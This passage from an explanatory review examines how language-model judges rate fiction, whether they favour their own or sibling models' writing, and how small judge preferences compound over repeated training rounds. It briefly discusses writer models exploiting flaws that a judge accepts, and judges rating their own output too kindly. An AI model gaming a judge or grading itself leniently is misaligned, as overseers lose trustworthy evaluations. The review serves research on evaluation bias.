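| Xia and colleagues | Votes by four models, which people then checked or replaced | 25% | 66.3% (GPT-4o) | 75.0% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Mostly writing experts | 50% | 64.3% (OpenAI's o3) | 74.3% |

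These judges do better than chance, but the best results are a poor guide to how an average judge performs. Across the 14 models in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), agreement with human preferences about writing averaged only 53.9%, and it varied widely by genre. The figures from Xia and colleagues may also be too high, because four models voted first on which story was best, and people chose for themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Xia and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, the model that both wrote and judged in Ou and colleagues' experiments. It picked the right story 53.5% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

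Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model in conditions closer to those of training. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The 46 online workers who compared these pairs preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. A reward model that agrees with readers on 78% of pairs of human stories may therefore be much worse at predicting which machine stories people will like.

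Training a reward model to write an explanation before choosing lowered its agreement with Reddit readers to 72%. But Li and colleagues found that their reward model predicted screenwriters' choices better when it wrote an analysis first. The results may differ because the two groups of readers value different things, or because different models wrote the explanations.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that judges differed much more when a person had written one passage and a model the other. On 1,120 such pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time, so it nearly always chose the passage they had rejected. OpenAI's o1 agreed 25.8% of the time, and its later o3 agreed 67.7% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-4o's agreement to 39.5%. Not every judge strongly prefers machine prose, so results from one model can't be generalized to the rest.

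GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all did worse than guessing on another of the sets, which draws on machine-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. They agreed with the experts on 38%, 40% and 41% of the pairs, respectively. This set is closer to the comparisons a judge makes in training, because the passages share a subject and differ mainly in how they are written. Experts typically object to clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation in such text, so the judges may have been rewarding some of what the editors removed.

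### Which features raise the score?

A researcher can find which features of a text affect a judge's verdict by changing one feature and having the judge score the text again. Overall agreement doesn't show this. Moëll (2026) used this method in *What is Good?* on five passages by well-known authors, with DeepSeek's R1 as the judge. Simplifying a passage's structure lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points out of ten, and replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.41, even though R1's reasoning included praise for word choice. A judge's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to what affects its scores.

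R1 may have been rewarding fame as well as style. In another part of the study, it named the author or work for six of 30 texts, including ones by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf. Removing Woolf's voice lowered her passage's score by 5.7 points, but it also removed much of the evidence that Woolf wrote it. Moëll tried to separate the two effects with new passages in the style of famous authors. These scored 7.8 on average, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but they were probably also worse writing. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would have scored the passages differently.

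If vocabulary also has little effect on other judges' decisions, single-word slop markers such as "shimmered" could spread by appearing in stories that win for their structure or voice, even if judges don't reward the words themselves. However, R1 might respond more strongly to adding "shimmered" to a story than to simplifying Woolf's vocabulary.

A preference for **length** has the clearest experimental support, at least for reward models. In Fein and colleagues' original data, the more popular story was longer in 65.25% of pairs. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this step chose the longer story in most cases. The bias came from human choices, though it isn't purely an error if people who write more also tend to write better. A similar preference in a model that judges its own stories could explain why the stories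 in Ou and colleagues' work grew longer.

Complaints about **dense figurative language** come mainly from critics. In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist wrote "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about the fiction of DeepSeek's R1. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the essay, *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases meant to impress the reader at once. *AI can't write good fiction* includes a story by a DeepSeek model in which a woman's shadow lies coiled under a table "like a serpent made of smoke". These critics describe what models write, and a judge's taste is only one possible reason for it.

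The evidence from judges is mixed. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude confused similes with metaphors so often that the researchers had people label them instead. GPT-4.1 used more figures of speech than any other model, with a simile in each of its 100 texts. The researchers suggest this may have lowered its originality score, which would mean more imagery doesn't always help. Christoph Heilig's tests with pseudo-literary nonsense come closer to isolating the effect of literary-sounding language.

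One example suggests that judges reward **stated emotion**. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked a model to choose between its own paragraph and one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. Both describe an uncomfortable dinner in a restaurant. The model's narrator explains that she witnessed "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The model preferred this version for its "emotional depth" and imagery, and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. The researchers chose the example to illustrate a problem, and one verdict isn't enough to tell how often judges reward spelled-out emotion.

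**Tidy endings** are easy to find in machine stories. In an example from *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), GPT-4o retells a prize-winning story about a father's guilt over his daughter. The original ends with the father drunk in a playground, shouting her name while other parents hurry their children away. GPT-4o's version ends with his hope that "maybe, just maybe, he could honor her memory by trying to change himself". An expert reader in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) disliked another machine passage partly because its last sentence explained what had just happened. Neither study asked a model to judge the endings. Giving a model the same story to judge with and without its closing lesson would be a simple way to test whether judges reward the lesson or models just tend to write it.

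Language-model judges may undervalue surprise. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay, but Llama's scores for surprise were unrelated to people's. Training a model with such a judge would do little to encourage twists, especially if the judge also favoured predictable text.

### Whose taste should a judge match?

All these comparisons treat some group of readers as correct, but readers also disagree with each other. Klinge and colleagues showed online participants ten pairs of stories of about 500 words each. One story in each pair had won a place in a flash-fiction competition, and the other was GPT-4o's version of the same premise. The participants, who didn't know which was which, enjoyed the machine story more in 67% of 505 comparisons. Many readers seem to prefer machine fiction, so a judge that also prefers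 it isn't necessarily wrong.

The same participants often recognised the machine stories as kitsch. Before reading, each picked one of four definitions of the word. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content rated the machine story kitschier 85.1% of the time, and those who defined it as easy to read and understand did so 70.6% of the time. The second group enjoyed the machine story 80% of the time when they thought it was kitschier, and 52% of the time when they thought the human story was. Participants who took kitsch to mean bad art mostly applied the word to the human stories. Klinge and colleagues conclude that enjoyment alone can't measure artistic value. Their study covers only ten premises and one model, but it shows that this kind of reader can still enjoy stories that are sentimental and easy to read.

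Experts tend to judge differently. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to that of prompted models 82.7% of the time, while lay readers did so 44.0% of the time. The lay readers often cited clarity, organisation and flow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". The study also argues that models can produce expert-level writing after fine-tuning on high-quality books. If so, the experts were objecting to the models' usual style rather than to machine writing in general.

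A judge can learn experts' taste but may then fail to predict other people's. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on about 1,000 machine paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them. The model matched expert choices on most of their test sets, and when nine other professional writers ranked new passages, it agreed with them 66% of the time. On the set judged by the public, it agreed only 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. On Xia and colleagues' own test, it picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time, also no better than chance. Differences in taste explain only part of that result, because the stories were longer than the paragraphs the model had learned from and models had helped choose the winners.

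How people read also affects what they like. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared human and machine translations of 15 recent novels. Readers preferred the human versions by a clear margin only when they read closely, while the machine versions scored higher on automatic measures. Each book had just two readers, and they often preferred whichever version they believed was human. Still, a judge trained on the choices of people who skimmed two stories may reward different things from one trained on the choices of people who read slowly.

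A sentimental style is weak evidence that a model was trained on its own judgments, since a reward model trained on lay readers' choices could encourage the same style. Training on experts' choices might produce a different style, though the model could still settle into a narrow set of habits that experts like.

Even with better data of the same kind, matching readers' choices also wouldn't penalize repetition across many stories, because these tests cover only one story or a few at a time. Someone who enjoys one story about a grieving father who resolves to change may not want the same ending in the next twenty, but a judge that perfectly predicted that reader's choice for each pair would still reward the ending every time.

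## Do judges prefer their own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency toward text by related models, such as a smaller version of the judge. A high win rate doesn't establish either one. If a judge picks its own stories over its rivals' 72% of the time, the stories may be better, or the judge may prefer machine prose in general, as Llama did in Tutone and colleagues' study. Only a preference that remains after accounting for both can be self-preference or family preference.

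Several research groups have tried to measure what remains. None of them trained a writing model on the judges' verdicts, so their results describe self-judges and sibling judges outside the training loop.

### Comparing judges on the same stories

The figures below are invented. The models Ash-Large and Ash-Small come from one laboratory, Birch and Cedar come from two others, and human authors wrote a fifth set of stories. Each row shows how often each set wins when one judge compares it with the other four.

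| Judge | Ash-Large's stories | Ash-Small's stories | Birch's stories | Cedar's stories | Human authors' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 55% | 45% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Ash-Large | 72% | 56% | 48% | 46% | 28% |
| Birch | 62% | 50% | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| Cedar | 60% | 50% | 52% | 58% | 30% |

Human readers choose Ash-Large's stories 55% of the time, so they consider them slightly better than average. Birch and Cedar, which have no tie to Ash-Large, choose them 61% of the time on average. Their rate is higher because they favour machine prose, which is also why they so rarely choose the human authors. Ash-Large chooses its own stories 72% of the time, 11 percentage points more than Birch and Cedar do. All the judges read the same stories, so neither the stories' quality nor a taste that all the models share can explain this gap.

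Ash-Large also chooses Ash-Small's stories 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the outside judges. That 6-point excess is family preference. If family preference adds the same 6 points when Ash-Large judges its own stories, the other 5 points are a preference for its own writing in particular.

In general, let $W(j,s)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives writer $s$, and let $O_j$ be the set of judges from outside $j$'s family. The excess is

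$$E(j,s) = W(j,s) - \frac{1}{|O_j|}\sum_{k \in O_j} W(k,s)$$

When $s$ is the judge itself, $E$ measures the excess for its own text. When $s$ is a sibling, $E$ measures family preference.

A judge can favor its own stories even if it chooses another model's more often. Birch chooses Ash-Large's stories slightly more often than its own, but it still chooses its own 60% of the time, while the outside judges choose them only 50% of the time. That 10-point difference is almost as large as Ash-Large's.

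The method treats the outside judges' verdicts as the measure of quality, so a judge that correctly favoured stories the others underrated would look biased. The outside judges are also biased themselves. When Birch favours its own stories, it lowers every other model's win rate, which accounts for a little of Ash-Large's apparent excess.

### Recognition or familiarity?

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate requests, which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other models with 73.5% accuracy.

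The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could still detect bias by comparing pairs of judges. If one model prefers its own summaries to a rival's 60% of the time and the rival prefers its own 55% of the time, the total exceeds 100%, so at least one model overrates its own summaries. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, reaching more than 90% accuracy with only 500 examples. The better a version was at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The correlation may also not extend to fiction. In an earlier test they cite, GPT-4 picked out its own ten-sentence fables less than half the time.

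*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges with people on 33,000 chatbot conversations in which users had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which undervalued their own answers. Because the study measured the gap against people's choices and not other judges', GPT-4's gap could partly reflect a taste that many models share.

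Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and prefer their own only because it is especially predictable to them. Most of the judges they could test favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. However, the researchers couldn't obtain the necessary probabilities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they didn't test the explanation on it.

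### Do judges favour their relatives?

If judges prefer text because it is familiar, they should also favour text by other models in their family, which resembles their own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared the families' answers to 194 general requests, in every pairing and in both orders. No model judged its own text.

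When the researchers compared the figures within each judge's row, Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16.0 points, while Yi appeared neutral at −0.4. These figures closely followed the quality of the families' answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers instead compared different judges on the same answers, Gemma favoured its family by 8.4 points, Qwen and Yi by 7.6 each, and Llama by 3.4. They also had three people judge 400 of the pairs, but excluded one whose ratings failed quality checks. Controlling for the verdicts on which the other two agreed didn't reduce the effect, which makes it less likely that the favoured answers were simply better.

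The results also suggest that judges prefer their own family's text partly because it is familiar. A judge's average surprise score was 0.69 for text by its own family and 1.38 for text by other families, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since some other factor could make a text both more predictable to a judge and better in its view. A stronger test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

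The judges also reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers appeared in the opposite order, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. Counting them as ties may hide some family preference. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average excess was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, but those pairs aren't a representative sample.

The study closest to fiction writing is *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026), which trained small models to give writers feedback on stories, using reward models based on human ratings. Three larger models then judged the feedback, including feedback from smaller models in their own families. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's win rate for a model family was above or below the average of the other two judges' rates.

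| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

Gemma and Llama favoured their siblings, but Qwen was harder on its sibling than the other judges were. Stahl and colleagues describe these biases as rather small, and some of them may have little to do with family. Gemma marked down Llama by 5.07 points but slightly favoured Qwen, whereas a bias based only on family would have lowered both scores about equally. Judges evidently have other preferences, which can produce differences as large as the supposed family effects.

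Qwen's result is especially puzzling because Awuni and colleagues studied the same generation of Qwen models and found a 7.6-point preference for the family. The type of text may matter. Some of the feedback also came from models trained with reinforcement learning, which could have moved Qwen's writing away from its family's usual style.

### How strongly do judges favour themselves?

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own output even when they are given a clear list of criteria. Twelve judges marked each criterion as met or not met. A program could check some of the criteria, such as a ban on commas, so the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.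 A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On instruction-following tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had ratios clearly above 1. On programming problems, most judges' ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's reached about 20. GPT-5 rarely made mistakes as a judge, so its ratio probably has a very small denominator, which can make a modest bias look very large. But when the researchers compared texts that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in each group where it had failures to assess.

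The researchers also used medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them subjective. The smallest Gemma model scored its own responses almost 11 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. GPT-5 scored its own more than 4 points higher, while the two Llama models showed no strong self-preference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about following instructions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, self-preference could be especially strong in fiction, since a program can check little of what makes a story good.

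Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two texts directly than when they assessed each text separately. They also found that self-preference was more closely related to length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own text than to perplexity. This conflicts with the view that familiarity explains most of the effect, although their tasks were very different from the chatbot conversations that Wataoka and colleagues used.

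The most recent models show the effect too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every model favoured its own answers, by between 0.32 positions for a Qwen model and 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

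How often a judge prefers its own answers is a poor measure of its bias, because it also depends on how good those answers are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers the best overall, so most of those wins were probably deserved. The Qwen model with the smallest bias ranked its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons, but this was still more favorable than the other judges' assessment. The results also depended on whether judges ranked or scored the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A judge can do both if it gives low scores to all the answers.

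When Ansari and colleagues revealed the name of each answer's author for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so the models must have been responding mostly to something in the answers themselves. Panickssery and colleagues had found, however, that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false, on one of two sets of news articles.

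The medical study can't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers from its model family, because the family measure includes the judge's own answers. Doctors also hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows only that each model judged its own answers more favourably than the other judges did.

### Is some self-preference deserved?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were correct. The models that performed best at a task also tended to judge it most accurately and to choose their own answers most often.

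The researchers then looked at comparisons in which only one answer was correct. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong. If it has the correct answer in 96 of 100 comparisons, and chooses its own answer in all of those and in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its choices in its own favour will be correct.

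Even the 86% figure may overstate the bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. They therefore collect verdicts on comparisons that leave out the judge's own answer. If a judge makes the same mistakes there, self-preference isn't the reason.

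Reasoning before deciding may reduce a judge's self-preference in some cases. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, especially on mathematics. But Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference when judges checked whether a text had followed instructions.

In fiction, it is much harder to tell whether a preference is deserved, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference in open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it through response style and training data. But any such study needs a substitute for the correct answer, and for stories the choice of substitute could decide the result. Experts and lay readers often prefer different stories, so the same verdict could seem fair to one group and biased to the other. Other models used as a panel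 might all underrate an unusual story that deserves to win.

A model's writing and its judgment also come from much the same training. If a model has learned that good stories end in reconciliation, it will tend to write such endings and to reward them. Its stories will suit its taste better than other models' stories do, even if it can't recognise which ones it wrote. Whether this preference counts as bias depends on whether the taste is bad.

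Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because those tasks often include things that can be checked. In a story, for example, a reader can check whether events happen in a sensible order. Stahl and colleagues used some stories that earlier researchers had damaged by swapping or deleting sentences. Researchers could damage a judge's own story in a similar way and see whether the judge still prefers it to an intact story by another model. This would show whether judges overlook faults in their own plots, but not whether they are right to prefer their own imagery.

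### How large and consistent is the effect?

The studies measure different things, so their figures can't be combined into a single estimate.

| Study | Texts judged | Who benefits | Average excess | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | General requests (mostly outside creative writing) | The judge's family | 6.7 points of win rate | +3.4 to +8.4 |
| Stahl and colleagues | Feedback on stories, but not stories themselves | The judge's family | 1.2 points of win rate | −2.8 to +3.8 |
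| Pombal and colleagues | Medical conversations (outside creative writing) | The judge itself | 1.4 points out of 100 | −2.1 to +10.9 |
| Ansari and colleagues | Medical answers (outside creative writing) | The judge itself | 1.22 positions out of eight | +0.32 to +2.94 |

The average is positive in every case, but individual judges can differ widely. In Pombal and colleagues' study of medical conversations, five of the twelve judges gave themselves lower scores than the panel did, after the researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency. Without the smallest Gemma model, the average excess would fall from 1.4 points to about 0.5. GPT models had some of the largest biases in several studies, while the results for Qwen varied by task.

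None of these studies compared models' verdicts on their own stories with those of outside judges. The closest study, on story feedback, found the least consistent preference for the judge's own model family, with an average excess of about one percentage point. Self-preference in fiction could be larger, since a judge's own stories should be more familiar to it than feedback from another model in its family, but the evidence from medicine and programming isn't enough to estimate how much larger.

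## How does a small preference grow over repeated rounds of training?

Even a slight preference can reshape a model's prose if every round of training applies it again. How far a style spreads depends on whether the judge's preference for it stays the same or grows as the style becomes more common. It also depends on whether each round penalises the model for moving away from its latest version or from the original one.

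A short illustrative calculation can separate these effects. It uses an idealised writer and judge and invented figures, so its results are not estimates of how much a real model drifts.

### The best update in one round

Training with a penalty looks for the writer that earns the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the writer's stories of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If a story $y$ earns the reward $r$, the best possible writer follows the earlier formula without its bonus for familiar text:

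$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One ideal round therefore multiplies each story's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. DPO is based on the same formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, gives DPO's implicit reward as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the formula solved for the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

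GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If two stories differ in reward by 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.001, one update multiplies the odds of the better story against the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If they have the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the reference model, and lowering $\beta$ does not raise the odds of the rarer one.

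According to the survey, a model trained without any penalty would maximise its score by giving all its probability to the single highest-scoring text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward. On that account, the penalty only counteracts the pressure, and developers have to tune it.

### Treating a style as one option

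Suppose that every story either has a certain style or lacks it, and that a share $p$ of the writer's stories have it. The log-odds of the style are

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 50% gives $L = 0$, 10% gives about −2.20 and 60% gives about 0.41. Log-odds are convenient here because multiplying the odds by $e^{r/\beta}$ adds $r/\beta$ to $L$.

The judge can favour the style for two reasons. It may have a fixed liking, which adds the same bonus to every story in the style however common the style is. Call that bonus, divided by $\beta$, $d$. The judge may also like familiar text, so that the reward rises with the log-probability that the current writer gives a story. Call the weight of this familiarity, again divided by $\beta$, $a$. If the stories with and without the style are otherwise equally good and equally varied, the difference in familiarity between them is $L$ itself. When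 each round uses the last writer as its reference model, the two effects add up to

$$L_{\text{new}} = (1+a)L + d$$

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) makes a similar simplification for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It treats a whole problem-solving strategy as one option with a fixed reward and reaches the same exponential form, but its argument applies only to a limited period of training.

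The term $a$ applies only when what a judge treats as familiar changes along with the writer. This might well be true of a self-judge, but only experiments can show whether it is. An unrelated judge or a frozen reward model may also prefer predictable text, but what it treats as predictable stays fixed during training, so that preference belongs in $d$.

### Three rounds with a mild preference

Let $d = 0.5$, so that each round multiplies the odds of the style by about 1.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, this corresponds to a reward bonus of only 0.05. The table shows the share of stories with the style after each round.

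| Starting share | Familiarity ($a$) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 19.1% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 0 | 15.5% | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 10.6% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| 60% | 0 | 71.2% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 72.8% | 84.3% | 92.6% |

If the judge has a fixed preference for a style and no preference for familiar writing, a style that starts in a tenth of the stories reaches a third of them in three rounds. If the judge also prefers familiar writing, the style barely spreads, because the other nine-tenths of the writer's output is more familiar to the judge. But if the style starts in 60% of the stories, the preference for familiar writing makes it spread faster.

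At 5%, familiarity outweighs the judge's liking and the style shrinks. The dividing line is the value of $L$ that an update leaves unchanged. Setting $L_{\text{new}} = L$ gives $aL + d = 0$, so

$$L^{*} = -\frac{d}{a}$$

Here $L^{*}$ is −2.5, or a share of 7.6%. Each round multiplies a style's distance from this threshold by $1+a$, so a style above it keeps gaining and a style below it shrinks toward zero. Change is slow near the threshold, so a style that starts at 10% needs 12 rounds to pass 50%, compared with five when $a$ is zero. Because $\beta$ divides both $d$ and $a$, it cancels out of the threshold, so a stronger penalty slows the drift but doesn't change which styles grow or shrink.

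A fixed preference for a stylistic habit can spread it even when it is rare, whereas a preference for familiar prose reinforces habits that are already common. A model's preference for its own familiar prose therefore wouldn't make a rare name like "Elara" prominent. Something else, such as copied examples or a fixed preference for names of that sort, would first have to make the name fairly common.

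Formulaic writing is an exception, because the judge's preference for familiarity applies to individual stories, and each story in a rare style can still be quite predictable. Suppose a writer has ten stories in one style, each with a probability of 1%, and 900 stories in other styles, each with a probability of 0.1%. The formulaic style starts at 10% of the output, but because each of its stories is ten times as likely as any story in another style, its share rises to 15% in one round with $a = 0.2$ and no fixed liking. Stock openings and endings could spread this way even from a minority position.

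The size of $a$ is unknown for real judges of fiction. The nearest estimates come from human ratings of chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the overall helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The weight on an answer's log-probability was 0.57 when measured with Llama 3.1's base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5's. But they averaged log-probability over tokens, and the raters' sense of what was familiar didn't change as a writer model was trained, so neither figure can be used as the value of $a$.

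### What the reference model does

The drift looks very different if every round measures the penalty from the original writer. The judge's sense of the familiar still follows the current writer, but the update starts again from the original log-odds, $L_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{ref}} + aL + d$$

If $a$ is zero, a style that starts at 60% rises to about 71% in the first round and stays there. If $a = 0.2$, it rises a little further, and its log-odds level off at $(L_{\text{ref}} + d)/(1-a)$, which corresponds to about 76%. When each round started from the last writer instead, the same preferences raised the style to 87% with $a = 0$ and 93% with $a = 0.2$ after three rounds, and it was still rising.

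The bound fails when the strength of familiarity, $a$, is 1 or more. Each round then adds at least $L_{\text{ref}} + d$ to the log-odds of this style, so they grow without limit. The analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which uses the log-probability itself as the reward, implies $a = 1$.

If the judge's taste is fixed, ten rounds that each use the previous round's writer as the reference model have the same effect as one round that uses the original model with a tenth of the penalty. Refreshing the reference model often therefore weakens the overall penalty, even when $\beta$ stays the same.

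Even a permanent reference model protects less as $\beta$ gets smaller. Halving $\beta$ doubles both $d$ and $a$, so the style that settled at 76% settles at 91% instead. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the best penalised writer does too, and it concludes that the writer can't collapse to a few outputs. The proof is sound, but a style can have a probability above zero and still never turn up. At the values of $\beta$ that GX-Chen and colleagues consider low, the result is effectively a single solution.

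The original model also has its own preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reference model that splits 99% to 1% between two responses, and warns that penalised training can turn this imbalance into the complete loss of the minority choice. In the simplified model, a style that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6% after a round with $d = 0.5$, and stays there if the reference never changes. A fixed reference therefore helps preserve the original model's range of styles, whether wide or narrow.

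### How GRPO enlarges small differences

In the calculation so far, halving the bonus halves its effect on the log-odds. This may not hold under GRPO, because it discards the size of the judge's preference. If one of four equally good stories opens with a neon sign and scores 8.1 while the others score 8.0, its advantage is +1.73, the same as if it had scored 9.0.

Groups are rarely so evenly matched, and differences in plot or length usually outweigh a preference of a tenth of a point. But those differences average out over many groups. Suppose the sign adds 0.1 to a story's score, and scores vary by one point for other reasons. Over 1,000 stories with the sign, chance moves the average score by only about 0.03, so the bonus is still large enough to influence training. A small preference has to be consistent to matter, and a judge model that follows the same instructions thousands of times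 has more opportunity to be consistent than many human raters with different tastes.

The effect can also strengthen as training proceeds. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation $s$ turns a bonus of $c$ into $c/s$, so $d$ becomes roughly $c/(s\beta)$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of two points gives $d = 0.5$, the value in the table. If the writer improves until the standard deviation is only half a point, the same bonus gives $d = 2$, and one ideal update would take a style from 10% to 45%. Once every story is competent, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from mannerisms the judge prefers.

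A DPO pair records which story won, but not by how much. A judge that always breaks near-ties in favour of stories with neon signs will therefore put those stories on the preferred side each time, however slight the preference. Kimi K2's update omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a small preference stays small.

How common a habit is at the start affects how likely it is to grow under any of these methods. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that, in mathematics, multiplying how often a writer produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it predicts which flaw will grow first. The judge can reward a style only if it appears in the stories being scored. If 1% of stories have the style, only about 4% of groups of four contain it, but at 10% about a third do. The simplified model updates every possible story at once, so it probably overstates how quickly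 a rare style takes off. It also overstates growth once a style is common. When 90% of stories have the style, every story has it in about two-thirds of groups, so the scores in those groups can't show whether the judge prefers it.

In practice, a language model may also be unable to reach the ideal update. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model may have no way to represent the ideal mixture of good outputs, while it can easily learn to repeat one good output token by token. When the penalty is weak (a small $\beta$), training then drifts toward a few outputs even when the formula predicts many. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and illustrates it with a toy model. If it holds for fiction, the formula understates how much variety is lost under a weak penalty. Experiments that train against one judge for a long time are a better guide to that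 loss than any formula.

### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists studied a similar process, called iterated learning, before language models existed. Each person in a chain learns a language or a rule from the previous person's examples, then produces examples for the next. Small biases that all the learners share can come to dominate what the chain passes on.

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). Each learner begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rules or styles. It updates these probabilities on its predecessor's examples, discards any options that fail some test, picks the most probable one that remains and writes new examples that follow it. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the chain settles on an option that passes the test and has at least as high a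 prior probability as any similar option that passes. In the simplest case, this is the option with the highest prior probability, even if its lead was tiny. They warn that this can harm creativity, because a second good way of writing disappears even when it was only slightly less probable than the first.

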